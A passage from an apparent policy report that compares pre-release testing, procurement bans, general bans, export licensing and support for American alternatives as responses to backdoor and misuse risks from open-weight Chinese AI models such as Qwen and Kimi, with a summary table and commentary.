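The table applies the three questions from the start of the report to each kind of measure. "General bans" here means laws against using or publishing a whole class of open-weight models, such as all Chinese ones.

| Measure | Does it reach the risky copies and users? | Do lawful uses survive? | Can a publisher of weights comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Only before publication, and mainly at home | Yes, after a delay, if the model passes | Yes, if its duties don't extend to strangers' changes |
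| Procurement bans | Yes for backdoors in government; no for misuse | Mostly | Yes, there is nothing it must do |
| General bans | Partly for backdoors; no for misuse | No | Only by not publishing |
| Export licensing | Only before publication | Yes, if officials license publication itself | Yes, if one licence covers all users |
| Support for alternatives | No, but it reduces reliance on Chinese models | Yes | Yes, because it is voluntary |

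Testing before release can keep a dangerous model from spreading at all, which no later measure can do. But the NSA could not make Moonshot submit to a review, and a fine from the Commission would have little effect on a laboratory with no business in Europe. Most lawful users would lose little by waiting up to 60 days. If a model fails testing, they lose the open version and at best get hosted access or a weaker release.

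Procurement bans suit the risk of backdoors because agencies know which computers they own and can check what runs on them. The bans don't stop criminals from using downloaded copies. Most private deployment, adaptation and research could continue, although contractors would face extra work and government researchers would need an exemption. Moonshot would lose sales to agencies but would not have to monitor or recall anything.

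A general ban would protect law-abiding companies from backdoors, but it would also end private deployment of the banned models and research on them, while attackers kept their copies. A Chinese developer could not comply, because it cannot change where its model comes from. A US ban might also fail in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it could conflict with the First Amendment, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan and Daniel Remler of CNAS thought procurement rules and published security findings would be more workable.

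Export licensing normally controls who receives an item and where, but a public download has no list of recipients. Officials could license the publication itself, which would preserve every lawful use, but the licence would then work like a pre-release review without necessarily including a safety test. If they required a licence for each customer or country, no one could publish weights. China's promise of automatic licences seems closer to licensing publication, the workable option.

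Government support for American models would not stop attackers, because a capable American model would be as easy to misuse as a Chinese one once its weights were public. But it would help the companies that now rely on Qwen or Kimi, and it would make a procurement ban much easier to obey. The government could also attach conditions to its support, such as requiring developers that accept public computing power to have their models tested before publishing the weights.
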